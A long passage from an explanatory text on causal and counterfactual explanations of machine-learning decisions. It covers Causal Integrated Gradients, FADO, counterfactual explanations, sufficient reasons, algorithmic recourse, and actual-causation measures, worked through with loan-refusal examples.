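Causal Shapley values take a lot of computation, and the bicycle model had only seven features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method to data with thousands of features. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves every feature in a straight line from the baseline to the input and credits each feature for the effect of its own movement. The causal version moves the features the same way but credits part of a feature's movement to that feature's causes.

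1. The analyst supplies a causal graph without loops.
2. For each feature that has causes in the graph, a small model learns to predict the feature from those causes.
3. At each point on the line, the method splits the feature's movement into the part that its causes predict and a remainder.
4. The feature gets credit for the remainder, and its causes get credit for the part they predict.

If x₁ causes x₂ and the model reads only x₂, the scores are

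R₁ = ∫ (∂f/∂x₂) × (∂x₂/∂x₁) × (dx₁/dα) dα

R₂ = ∫ (∂f/∂x₂) × (∂x₂/∂α) dα,

where α goes from 0 to 1 along the line, and ∂x₂/∂α is the movement in x₂ that x₁ does not predict. The scores still sum to f(x) − f(x′). In the lending example, with an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, the job loss predicts the default perfectly, so there is no remainder. The job loss gets a score of 1, and the default, which is the only thing the lender looks at, gets 0. Michiels and colleagues intend features outside the model to receive credit, but they acknowledge that the method concentrates credit on root causes and may undervalue the steps in between.

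They ran three tests. The first used artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and a known causal model, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true causal effect. On features with no causes of their own, Causal Integrated Gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly and causal Shapley values came close, while ordinary Integrated Gradients did considerably worse. Causal Integrated Gradients took minutes, while the Shapley methods took hours. Both causal methods had the true equations for the features, so this test measures how well they use correct causal knowledge.

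The second test used simulated cells, in which known transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) drive development. The method identified these factors better than the other methods tested. Causal Shapley values were too slow to include.

The third used real blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system. A network learned to use the activity of 6,941 genes to predict which cells had received it. Nobody knows the true graph, so Michiels and colleagues took one from OmniPath, a database of published findings. They checked the rankings against a second graph, which another program had inferred partly from the same data. Causal Integrated Gradients scored two to three times as high as ordinary Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on a measure of how highly a method ranks the transcription factors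 that respond to interferon. The older methods were better at ranking the genes whose activity changed most.

This last test partly favours the method by design, because the method moves credit towards the top of the graph and the test measures whether regulators near the top rank highly. Michiels and colleagues reply that the scores also track what happens in individual cells, which a fixed graph could not do alone. They describe the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and say it is not meant for debugging a model.

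### FADO

A scientist who wants to know what causes an outcome may not need to explain a model. Flaxman and colleagues designed FADO to estimate, from a table of data, how intervening on each feature would affect the real outcome.

FADO is a neural network with 14.2 million parameters, trained to predict the true effect of every feature from the data alone. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on artificial datasets generated from 11 families of causal models. They had written the equations, so they could calculate the true effects. The user supplies a table with 3 to 15 features (64 in a larger version) but no causal graph. The causal knowledge comes from the choice of training examples, which determines what kinds of causal model the network treats as likely.

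They tested it on 500 new artificial models of each type. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for models with five features. The LiNGAM algorithm reconstructs the causal graph by assuming that effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

| Type of data | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bell-curve noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
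| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Random neural networks | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Hidden common causes | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Mixed data types | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

SHAP explains predictions, so its low correlations are not a defect, but they show how risky it is to read SHAP scores as effects on the outcome. FADO's results probably overstate how well it would do on other models, since the test models came from the same families as its training data. Even so, do-Shapley, which had the true causal model, did better than FADO when there were hidden common causes, with correlations of 0.94 against 0.80 in one family and 0.98 against 0.91 in another.

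FADO is better at finding causes than at measuring them. In a test where one feature directly caused the outcome, FADO estimated an effect of 0.66, about half the true average of 1.33. It correctly assigned effects of about zero to features that were consequences of the outcome, while SHAP ranked those features highly.

FADO did worse on real data from a marketing experiment, in which a company emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO gave this column an effect of +1.03 and the email −0.01, although changing the column could not make anyone visit the website. SHAP also ranked the copied column first. On 124 other randomised trials, without added columns, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. These cases are easy because, with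 randomisation, a simple comparison of the two groups already gives the treatment effect.

FADO's output is also an average over everyone in the table. It might help a lender learn what makes borrowers default, but it cannot explain why one applicant was refused.

### When the causal graph is unknown or disputed

Data often cannot show which causal graph is right. If job loss and default always occur together, the records look the same whether job loss causes default, default causes job loss, or illness causes both, so more records of the same kind would not help.

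Flaxman and colleagues prove that in such a case, as the data grow, the estimate from an ideal version of FADO approaches an average over all the causal models that fit, weighted by how common each was in training. This average may be wrong under every one of those models. The same would happen if an analyst averaged the causal Shapley values in the lending example. With equal weight on the two possible directions, the job loss would score 1/8 and the default 3/8, but the correct scores are either 1/4 and 1/4 or 0 and 1/2. Reporting both possibilities is more honest and shows the reader what the disagreement is about.

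FADO's uncertainty estimates are only partly reliable. Its less certain estimates tend to be less accurate, but for linear data with bell-curve noise, where the direction of causation cannot be recovered, its 95% intervals contained the true effect of a real cause only about 25% of the time.

Michiels and colleagues tested Causal Integrated Gradients with incorrect causal graphs. Removing or reversing arrows made the method less accurate, while adding false ones did almost no harm. It therefore seems safer with this method to include a doubtful arrow than to omit it, provided its direction is right. A hidden common cause is harder to deal with, because the method counts its influence as a direct effect of the feature.

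Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, start from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that explaining an event means summarising its causal history. According to Flaxman and colleagues, the 2026 version of that report proves that no method can meet all of its requirements for an explanation without causal assumptions. Someone with no causal graph can still compute scores from independent changes, because the only causal assumption needed is that the inputs produce the output. These scores can show that the lender ignores job losses, but not whether preventing job losses would reduce refusals.

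Even the asthma story's explanation about intensive care, which came from conversations with doctors, is open to some dispute. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjusting for other differences, it found that patients with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of patients without asthma (95% interval 0.44 to 0.97). If better access to intensive care were the whole explanation, we would expect this advantage to disappear when all the patients were critically ill.

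However, sepsis is a different condition, and the same pattern would also appear if doctors admitted people with asthma sooner, because those patients would be less ill on arrival. An unmeasured factor with a hazard ratio of about 2 could account for the result, according to the study's calculations. A trial that randomly assigned care would distinguish between these explanations, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. A hospital therefore has to rely partly on its doctors' judgement about why patients with asthma survived.

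## Counterfactual explanations and sufficient reasons

To learn how to get a loan, a rejected applicant only needs to know which changes to the application would have led to approval, not why other borrowers default. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving people this information with every automated decision. It defines a counterfactual explanation as one that names some variables and their values, then gives other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval.

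### Searching for the nearest approval

Many changes would reverse a typical refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for one that alters the input as little as possible. Let x be the applicant's input, z an altered version of it, and y the desired output. The search solves

min over z, max over λ: λ(f(z) − y)² + d(x, z).

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d(x, z) is the distance between the two inputs. The computer finds the best z for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(z) is close enough to y. This is like training a neural network, except that the model stays fixed and the input changes.

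For the distance, they suggest

d(x, z) = Σ |x_k − z_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance of people's values from the middle value. A change then counts as small if people vary widely in that feature. Adding up absolute changes also tends to favour answers that alter only a few features.

Other distances can give very different answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They asked what would have led the network to predict an average result, using squared distances. These are the answers for two white students:

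| | Student 1, grades | Student 1, test | Student 2, grades | Student 2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.7 | 48.0 | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Nearest answer, raw units | −1.6 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Nearest answer, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 | 2.9 | 34.1 |

Test scores vary far more than grades, but in raw units a one-point change in either counts the same. The search therefore mainly changed the grades, and gave them values no student could have.

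The lending rule has only yes-or-no features, and the suggested formula usually fails for these. It divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero when most applicants share the same value. A simple alternative is to count the features that change. Ana's two nearest counterfactuals then each change one feature, giving her either an adequate income or a low debt. Ben's two nearest each change two features, removing his default and one of his other problems.

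A single counterfactual shows only part of what the decision depended on. If Ben's letter mentions his default and his income, he might conclude that his debt didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race. In their example, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race, which is evidence that the network treated those students differently because of it. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

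### Sufficient reasons

Sufficient reasons are the smallest sets of feature values that fix a decision. Formally, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S,

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of S is also sufficient. Some researchers call it an abductive explanation or a prime implicant.

Ben has two sufficient reasons, {default} and {income, debt}, which are the two causes that overdetermine his refusal. Ana has only one, {income, debt}.

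A counterfactual identifies a set of features that can reverse the decision if they change together. The set is minimal if changing only some of those features would not reverse the decision. The same person can have one minimal set with a single feature and another with three.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the list of sufficient reasons for a decision determines the list of smallest changes that reverse it, and vice versa. The smallest sets of features whose change can reverse the decision are exactly the smallest sets that include at least one feature from every sufficient reason. The researchers derive this from Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems.

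1. If a change leaves some sufficient reason untouched, that reason still fixes the decision. A reversing change must therefore alter at least one feature from every sufficient reason.
2. Now take any set that includes a feature from every sufficient reason. The features outside it do not contain a complete sufficient reason, so they do not fix the decision. Some values of the features inside the set will therefore reverse it.

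The same argument works with the two lists swapped, so each sufficient reason is also a smallest set that includes a feature from every smallest reversing change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this relationship with the same function as our lending rule, using an example that corresponds to an approved applicant whose only problem is low income.

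| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Smallest reversing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, refused | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| Ben, refused | {default}, {income, debt} | {default, income}, {default, debt} |
| Low income only, approved | {debt, default} | {debt}, {default} |

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some smallest change that reverses the decision. All three of Ben's problems pass this test, although none passes the but-for test. The approved applicant's low income fails it, because no smallest change that reverses the approval involves income. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects these smallest changes to actual causes, the subject of the next section.

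### How the number of answers grows

Suppose a lender checks n separate pairs of problems and refuses anyone who has both problems in at least one pair. An applicant who has all 2n problems has n sufficient reasons for refusal, one for each pair. To get approved, the applicant must fix one problem in every pair. Each pair gives two choices, so there are 2ⁿ smallest reversing changes. With ten pairs, there are 10 sufficient reasons and 1,024 smallest reversing changes.

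The numbers of reversing changes and sufficient reasons swap if a lender refuses people only when they have at least one problem in every pair. The same applicant can then get approved by fixing both problems in any one of the n pairs, so there are n reversing changes. A sufficient reason needs one problem from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ sufficient reasons.

By the duality, the shorter list contains all the information in the longer one. The first lender can list the ten pairs and tell the applicant to fix one problem in each, instead of printing 1,024 answers. Ben's letter could say that he needs to be free of the default and improve either his income or his debt, which covers both of his answers in one sentence.

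*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a computer can find all the smallest reversing changes for a decision tree, but not all the sufficient reasons, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. Each smallest reversing change leads to a different end point of the tree, so there can't be more changes than end points.

Models that combine many trees can have far more counterfactuals per prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues took 3,755 predictions by such models on 21 public datasets and tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features. The search finished within five minutes for 3,327 of them. These predictions had between 1 and 17,697 counterfactuals each, with a median of 19. Different values of one feature count as different counterfactuals, so 19 counterfactuals may involve only a few features. Finding just one smallest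 counterfactual was much easier, taking about a second on average, and the median one changed a single feature.

### Who chooses the answer

By picking a method, a programmer makes much of the decision about which counterfactual to report. Ignatiev and colleagues ran three existing methods on the tree models and a set of small neural networks, generating one counterfactual per prediction with each method. The table shows the average number of features changed.

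| Method | Tree models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 20.1 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, although its distance measure is meant to favour changing few. It also found no valid counterfactual in about one case in ten. Twenty tiny changes may be easier to make than one large one, so the comparison doesn't show that its counterfactuals are harder to act on, though few people could follow a letter with 20 instructions.

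Scaling features by their spread in the training data is also a problem. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that this spread has nothing to do with how hard a change is for the applicant. An extra year in the same job might be equivalent to an extra $5,000 of income based on one lender's data, but $10,000 based on a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice even if they would make the same decisions.

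Measuring distance by the money, time and effort each change requires would make more sense, but these vary from person to person, and the lender doesn't know them. It could learn more by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues think this would be a disaster for privacy. They call this the autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's lives to give them advice that respects their choices.

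Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations instead of one supposedly ideal one. Their search can start from several random points, and each different solution it finds becomes an explanation. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) was built to produce such varied explanations. Ben could then choose between raising his income and reducing his debt, and he knows better than the lender which is easier.

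Barocas and colleagues agree that this helps, but they doubt that firms will give many answers, because enough varied ones could let someone reconstruct the model. The lender may also choose answers that serve its own interest. For instance, it could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at the most profitable interest rate without mentioning that further changes would bring a lower rate. Dividing credit for the outcome among the changes, as Belahcen and Mussard do, doesn't remove this discretion, since the lender has already picked the counterfactual.

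### What has to stay the same

Advice to Ana to raise her income omits that she must also avoid a default, or the lender will refuse her again. The usual definition of a counterfactual covers this by assuming that all other variables stay constant, but applicants may not know what those variables are. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who changes careers while following advice to earn more and owe less, without knowing that the model also rewards a long time in the same job.

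No method can avoid this problem by mentioning only changes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can have all three of these properties for every model and every input:

- **Success.** It always gives at least one explanation.
- **Novelty.** The explanation contains only values that differ from the person's current ones.
- **Strong validity.** Anyone who has the values in the explanation gets a different decision.

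Ana's case shows why. An adequate income does not guarantee approval, even with low debt, because an applicant who has both but also has a recent default is refused. Adding a clean record would guarantee approval, but Ana already has one, so novelty excludes it. Ben's case does not have this problem, because everyone with an adequate income and no recent default gets a loan.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the decision changes if the person makes the listed changes and no others. Ignatiev and colleagues give up novelty instead of weakening the guarantee. Their explanations list what to change and what to keep, and guarantee the new decision whatever happens to the remaining features. They prove that one can always build such an explanation by finding a smallest change that reverses the decision, then a sufficient reason for the new decision that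 includes that change. In Ana's case, the explanation would be that if she raises her income and keeps her record clean, she will get the new decision whatever her debt.

This advice is better but can be much longer. For the tree models, the average explanation listed 2 features to change and 8 to keep. For the neural networks, it listed 2 to change and about 21 to keep, on datasets with an average of 27 features. At that length, the guarantee amounts to little more than an instruction to change two features and keep everything else the same.

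### From changed features to actions

A person cannot edit a feature directly, and an action that changes one feature may change others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that earning $5,000 more would lead to approval. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, the length of employment drops to zero, and an extra $5,000 may not be enough. If the applicant waits for a raise instead, the length of employment grows in the meantime, so a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough.

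Applicants can also overshoot. If a model favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, an applicant who takes too long to follow the advice could pass through the favourable range. A change that improves someone's credit may also harm them in other ways, as when staying in a job to build up years of employment means giving up better health insurance elsewhere.

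Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, respond by searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. They treat each action as an intervention in a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable is produced by others. The problem becomes

min over A: cost(A), such that f(x_A) ≠ f(x),

where A is a set of interventions and x_A is the person's situation after A and all its effects.

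In their main example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves anyone for whom salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. Without a causal model, the two simplest answers are to earn $25,000 more or to have $5,000 more in the bank. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings.

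Karimi and colleagues compute the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps.

1. Work out the unobserved part from the applicant's current values. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so other savings are $2,500.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Someone who followed the plain advice about salary would have aimed for a raise of $25,000, two and a half times the raise they needed.

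Karimi and colleagues also compare the $10,000 raise with the plain answer of saving $5,000 more, and report that saving takes about twice as much effort. This result is less convincing, because they measure effort as a share of each feature's range in the data. Barocas and colleagues object to this kind of scale, and many people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise.

If the causal model is right, the easiest intervention never takes more effort than the plain counterfactual, provided that both are feasible, because the search considers both. Karimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 people whom models trained on a German credit dataset had classified as risky. The plain recommendations took 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the plain advice was to wait six years. The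 causal method advised waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. These figures assume that the causal equations are correct, but Karimi and colleagues chose the graph themselves and fitted the equations to the data by linear regression.

The method needs a complete causal model with no hidden common causes, and the previous section showed that people rarely have one. It also doesn't yet handle the job example, because a new job changes income and length of employment at once, and Karimi and colleagues leave such actions for later work.

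Recommendations also depend on timing. The fall in Ben's income led to his debt and default, so a causal model of that history would recommend a better-paid job, even though a raise now would not erase the default. Karimi and colleagues assume that the same equations describe what would have happened and what will happen next. To advise Ben correctly, the model would need separate variables for his income last year and his income now.

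### When the lender retrains its model

Recommended changes often take months, and lenders regularly retrain their models. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail after retraining because it lies just across the boundary between refusal and approval. If the lender in the salary example raises its threshold from $225,000 to $230,000, it will again refuse an applicant who followed the advice exactly. Another $2,000 of salary would have prevented this, so advice is safer if it asks for more than the current model requires.

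Several methods try to estimate how much more change is worthwhile. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) samples models that the lender might plausibly use and favours changes that would lead many of them to approve the applicant. It reports that its recommendations remain valid when the model changes more often than those of competing methods, and perform about as well on other measures.

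*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six methods designed to be robust and two standard ones under eight kinds of model change on four datasets. It finds that the ranking of the methods depends on the kind of change, so it is hard to say which is safest. Some methods have a mathematical guarantee against limited changes to a network's parameters, but the paper finds these guarantees not very informative. Calling a method "robust" therefore means little without specifying the kind of change, and a lender that wants to promise lasting advice would have to predict how it will retrain its model.

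The advice can also change the model. Suppose a lender tells many people to reduce their debt, and they do so by borrowing from relatives, whose loans do not appear in credit records. They now look like safe borrowers, but they default as often as before. When the lender retrains the model on their records, the new model gives less weight to low debt and may refuse the next person who follows the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines advice as performatively valid if everyone who would gain the old model's approval by following it would also be approved by the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who acted on the advice. Paying off debt out of higher earnings would be more likely to meet this standard, because it makes people better able to repay as well as making them look safer.

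A lender could also honor the explanation it gave. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a person who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed since. A lender that retrained its model would then sometimes have to lend to people the new model predicts will default.

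## Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

To dispute the refusal, Ben needs to know which of his three problems the lender acted on. Advice about what to change does not tell him this, and none of the three counts as a cause under the but-for test. Theories of actual causation are attempts to identify what caused a particular outcome. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known one, and Halpern published a modified version in 2015.

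### Halpern's definition

The definition applies to a structural causal model, so someone has to write down how each variable depends on the others. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, state three conditions that a set of variables X must meet to be an actual cause of an outcome:

- **Both happened.** The variables in X had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
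- **The outcome depends on X.** There are other values for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that changing X while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- **Nothing is superfluous.** No smaller part of X would do.

In symbols, the dependence condition requires some x′ and W for which

Y ≠ y under do(X = x′, W = w),

where y is the actual outcome and w the actual values of W. The variables in W are witnesses. Without any, the condition is the but-for test applied to sets.

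We hold witnesses fixed because removing a cause can trigger its backup. In Lewis's example, two assassins target a dictator, and the second is a backup who never fires. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first shot, the dictator lives, so the first shot is an actual cause. Witnesses must keep their actual values, so an analyst cannot create a dependence by inventing different circumstances.

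### Ben's refusal under the two programs

The parallel program runs both tests, pair_test and default_test, on every applicant, and Ben fails both. Holding either result or any of his problems fixed can only help keep him refused, so witnesses make no difference. The actual causes among his three features are therefore the same pairs that the but-for test on sets picks out, {default, income} and {default, debt}. Each feature is part of a cause, but none is a cause by itself.

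In 2004 Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade such cases. As Urbaniak and colleagues summarise it, a factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must move off their actual values before the outcome depends on the factor. Ana's income and debt each have k = 0, so each has a degree of 1. Each of Ben's problems has k = 1 and a degree of 1/2. In a vote won 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

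Unlike Shapley values, these numbers do not divide a total. They also do not depend on how many different sets a factor belongs to. Ben's default appears in both pairs and his income in only one, but each gets 1/2, whereas their Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/6. Urbaniak and colleagues mention one team that tried the measure on database queries, found the rankings unintuitive and replaced it. They also cite a 2010 experiment in which the measure predicted better than competing models how people share out responsibility within a group.

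The sequential program looks at income and debt only if it finds no default. Its equations are

```
pair_test = (NOT recent_default) AND low_income AND high_debt
refuse    = recent_default OR pair_test
```

pair_test equals 1 only if the program runs the test and the applicant fails it. The program never runs the test for Ben, so his pair_test equals 0. If we removed his default, the program would run the test, he would fail it, and the lender would still refuse him. But if we removed the default and held pair_test at 0, the lender would approve him. His default is therefore an actual cause by itself, with pair_test as the witness. Changing his income or debt would not get him approved, whatever we held fixed, because his default would still lead to a refusal.

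| | Actual causes of Ben's refusal | Responsibility of default, income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Program runs both tests | {default, income}, {default, debt} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Program stops at the default | {default} | 1, 0, 0 |

Inputs and outputs cannot settle which row is right, so an auditor needs the code, or a log of which tests the program ran.

### The Old Boys' Club Bank

A refusal can involve a forbidden reason, and then the difference between the rows becomes serious. The Old Boys' Club Bank, which never checked Alice's bad credit because she is a woman, has this policy:

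```
failed_check = male AND bad_credit
loan         = male AND NOT failed_check
```

For Alice, failed_check is 0. If we hold it at 0 and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. No choice of witness makes her credit an actual cause.

| Method | Alice's gender | Alice's credit |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one factor at a time | not a cause | not a cause |
| But-for test on sets | half of a joint cause | half of a joint cause |
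| SHAP, compared with a man with good credit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Actual causation | a cause | not a cause |

SHAP has to give the two conditions equal scores here because it uses only the rule that the bank lends to men with good credit, and both conditions play the same role in that rule. For Bob, a man with bad credit, the definition gives the opposite result from Alice's. His credit is a cause, because the bank checked it and better credit would have got him the loan, but his gender is not.

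The hypothetical applicant in Alice's case has bad credit but has not failed the check, which is impossible under the bank's rules. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that the verdict does not depend on this hypothetical alone. Credit can affect this bank's decision only through a failed check, and Alice did not fail the check, so someone who distrusts hypothetical cases could reach the same verdict by tracing what happened to her application.

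### The choice of variables

Critics of the definition object that its verdicts depend on which variables the analyst puts in the model. Alice's case is enough to show that they have a point. Suppose the analyst records whether she passed a credit check instead of whether she failed one:

```
passed_check = male AND good_credit
loan         = passed_check
```

The policy is the same, but gender is no longer a cause by itself, because a man with bad credit does not pass and holding passed_check at its actual value of 0 guarantees a refusal. The only actual cause is now gender and credit together, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Changing only how the policy is represented has moved half of the responsibility to a credit record that nobody looked at.

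One can reply that the smaller model leaves out the fact that matters, because "did not pass" covers both people who failed the check and people who never had one. If the model also includes failed_check, and an applicant passes by being a man who did not fail, gender is again a cause by itself. Adding variables can make a single factor a cause, but it cannot stop one from being a cause as long as the larger model agrees with the smaller one about every intervention on the old variables, because the old witness still works.

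That leaves the risk of adding variables that don't belong. An analyst who wanted to blame Alice's credit could write

```
barred = female AND good_credit
loan   = good_credit AND NOT barred
```

These equations again give the same decisions. Alice is not "barred", because her credit is bad, and if we keep her not "barred" and improve her credit, she gets the loan. Her credit is therefore now the cause, rather than her gender. But these equations describe a bank that looks at credit first and considers gender only when the credit is good, and anyone who watched the Old Boys' Club Bank at work could see that it checks gender first.

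The choice of variables is not arbitrary when someone can check which steps took place, as in a short program or an office with written procedures. Nobody has a complete list of the steps that led to a death or a bankruptcy, so two careful analysts may build different causal models and name different causes.

### Replacing the search with an average

The definition also has practical problems. It gives yes-or-no answers, its usual form assumes that nothing in the model is random, and checking it can mean trying every set of causes with every set of witnesses. One witness set is enough to make something a cause, however unlikely that set is. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a lit match far from a petrol station. The match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a blaze. The definition counts the match as a cause, just as it would if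 the person had dropped it beside the pump, although most people would assign less responsibility in the squirrel case.

Their alternative, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), asks how often witnesses reveal a dependence instead of whether any do. To score one factor, a computer repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw values for everything in the model that is left to chance.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes the factor, a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values, and alternative values for the candidates.
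3. Run the model with the candidates at their actual values, and check that the outcome stays the same.
4. Run it again with the same chance values and witnesses but the alternative values, and check whether the outcome changes.

The score is the share of runs that pass both checks, scaled by how often the draws include the factor. For a numerical outcome such as a price, the method measures how far the results of the two runs are from the actual value. The user chooses the probabilities for drawing causes and witnesses, and can give highly unusual circumstances little weight.

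Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a set of candidates contributes a positive amount exactly when it meets every condition in Halpern's definition of an actual cause except minimality. The proof assumes that the variables are numerical, that every combination of candidates and witnesses has some chance of being drawn, that every alternative value does too, and that no candidate is fully determined by the others, along with some further conditions. The actual causes are the sets with positive contributions that contain no smaller such set.

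A version of the bank example that includes chance illustrates the method. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects anyone it does not check. It also makes occasional exceptions, such as lending to 5% of the men who fail the check.

| Method | Alice, gender | Alice, credit | Bob, gender | Bob, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| PCI without witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
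| PCI with failed_check as a witness | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

Only the version with a witness ranks Alice's gender above her credit. Her credit still scores 0.199, which Urbaniak and colleagues defend by arguing that the bank checks some women, so her credit might have mattered.

Ben's case suggests that such scores depend partly on which combinations we choose to count. Suppose we draw every non-empty set of his problems equally often and hold pair_test fixed in half of the runs. That gives 14 equally likely combinations, and a problem's score is the share of these combinations that include it and end in approval. If we change only one problem at a time, there are six combinations.

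| Program | Problems changed | Default | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs both tests | Any set | 3/14 | 2/14 | 2/14 |
| Stops at the default | Any set | 7/14 | 4/14 | 4/14 |
| Runs both tests | One at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops at the default | One at a time | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

When any set can change, Ben's income scores twice as high under the program that never reads it. The income gets credit for runs that change it and the default together, even though only removing the default affects the result in those runs. Changing one problem at a time removes this undeserved credit, but then all three problems score 0 when the lender runs both tests, and the method is no better than the but-for test. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend trying several set sizes and checking whether the ranking holds. Here the default never ranks below the others, so the ranking is more reliable than the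 sizes of the scores.

### How well the average works

Urbaniak and colleagues first tested PCI on an artificial outcome with a known structure. Two of its six random inputs add to the outcome. Of another two, only the larger counts. The fifth counts only while a gate is open, and the sixth has no effect. The researchers picked two cases, one with the gate closed and one with it open, and checked whether the scores matched the structure. For example, the gated input should score about zero when the gate is closed.

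All ten checks in the main results passed, but two others that were considered failed, both involving the gated input. Its score rose from 0.11 with the gate closed to 0.25 with it open, a difference too small to separate from sampling noise even with 20,000 draws per intervention. The gated input scored well below an ordinary input with the same coefficient when the gate was closed, as it should, but it also scored clearly lower when the gate was open. The test therefore supports PCI's handling of preemption less firmly than the ten passes suggest.

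The scaling test builds on a standard puzzle in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives first. It uses many copies of the puzzle, each with its own bottle and pair of children, and the task is to identify which child in each pair broke the bottle. An exhaustive search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, or four bottles, where it had 65,025 combinations of causes and witnesses to try. PCI reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. With witnesses, it identified the right child more than 85% of the time up to 73 to 89 variables, though a summary elsewhere in the paper puts the limit at about 60. In matched runs, its accuracy averaged 94% with witnesses and 86% without.

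These results are good, since guessing would be right half the time, but the puzzle is easy for sampling. Exactly one child in each pair is responsible, the pairs do not affect one another, and a set of witnesses that works still works when more are added. The benchmark also compares sampling only with plain enumeration, not with the faster exact solvers that other researchers have built.

PCI has also been run on a property-valuation model in commercial use, with components trained on millions of data points. SHAP gave almost all the credit to a few variables near the end of the calculation, while PCI spread it over variables further upstream. Outsiders cannot judge which explanation is more sensible, because nobody knows the right answer for this model and the names of its variables are confidential. Urbaniak and colleagues present the case as evidence that the method can run at this scale,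 not that its scores are correct.

### What the average costs

PCI needs a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened under each intervention. Lenders have one for their own programs, but few have one for their applicants' lives. If an equation in the model is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and no one can detect the error from the scores alone.

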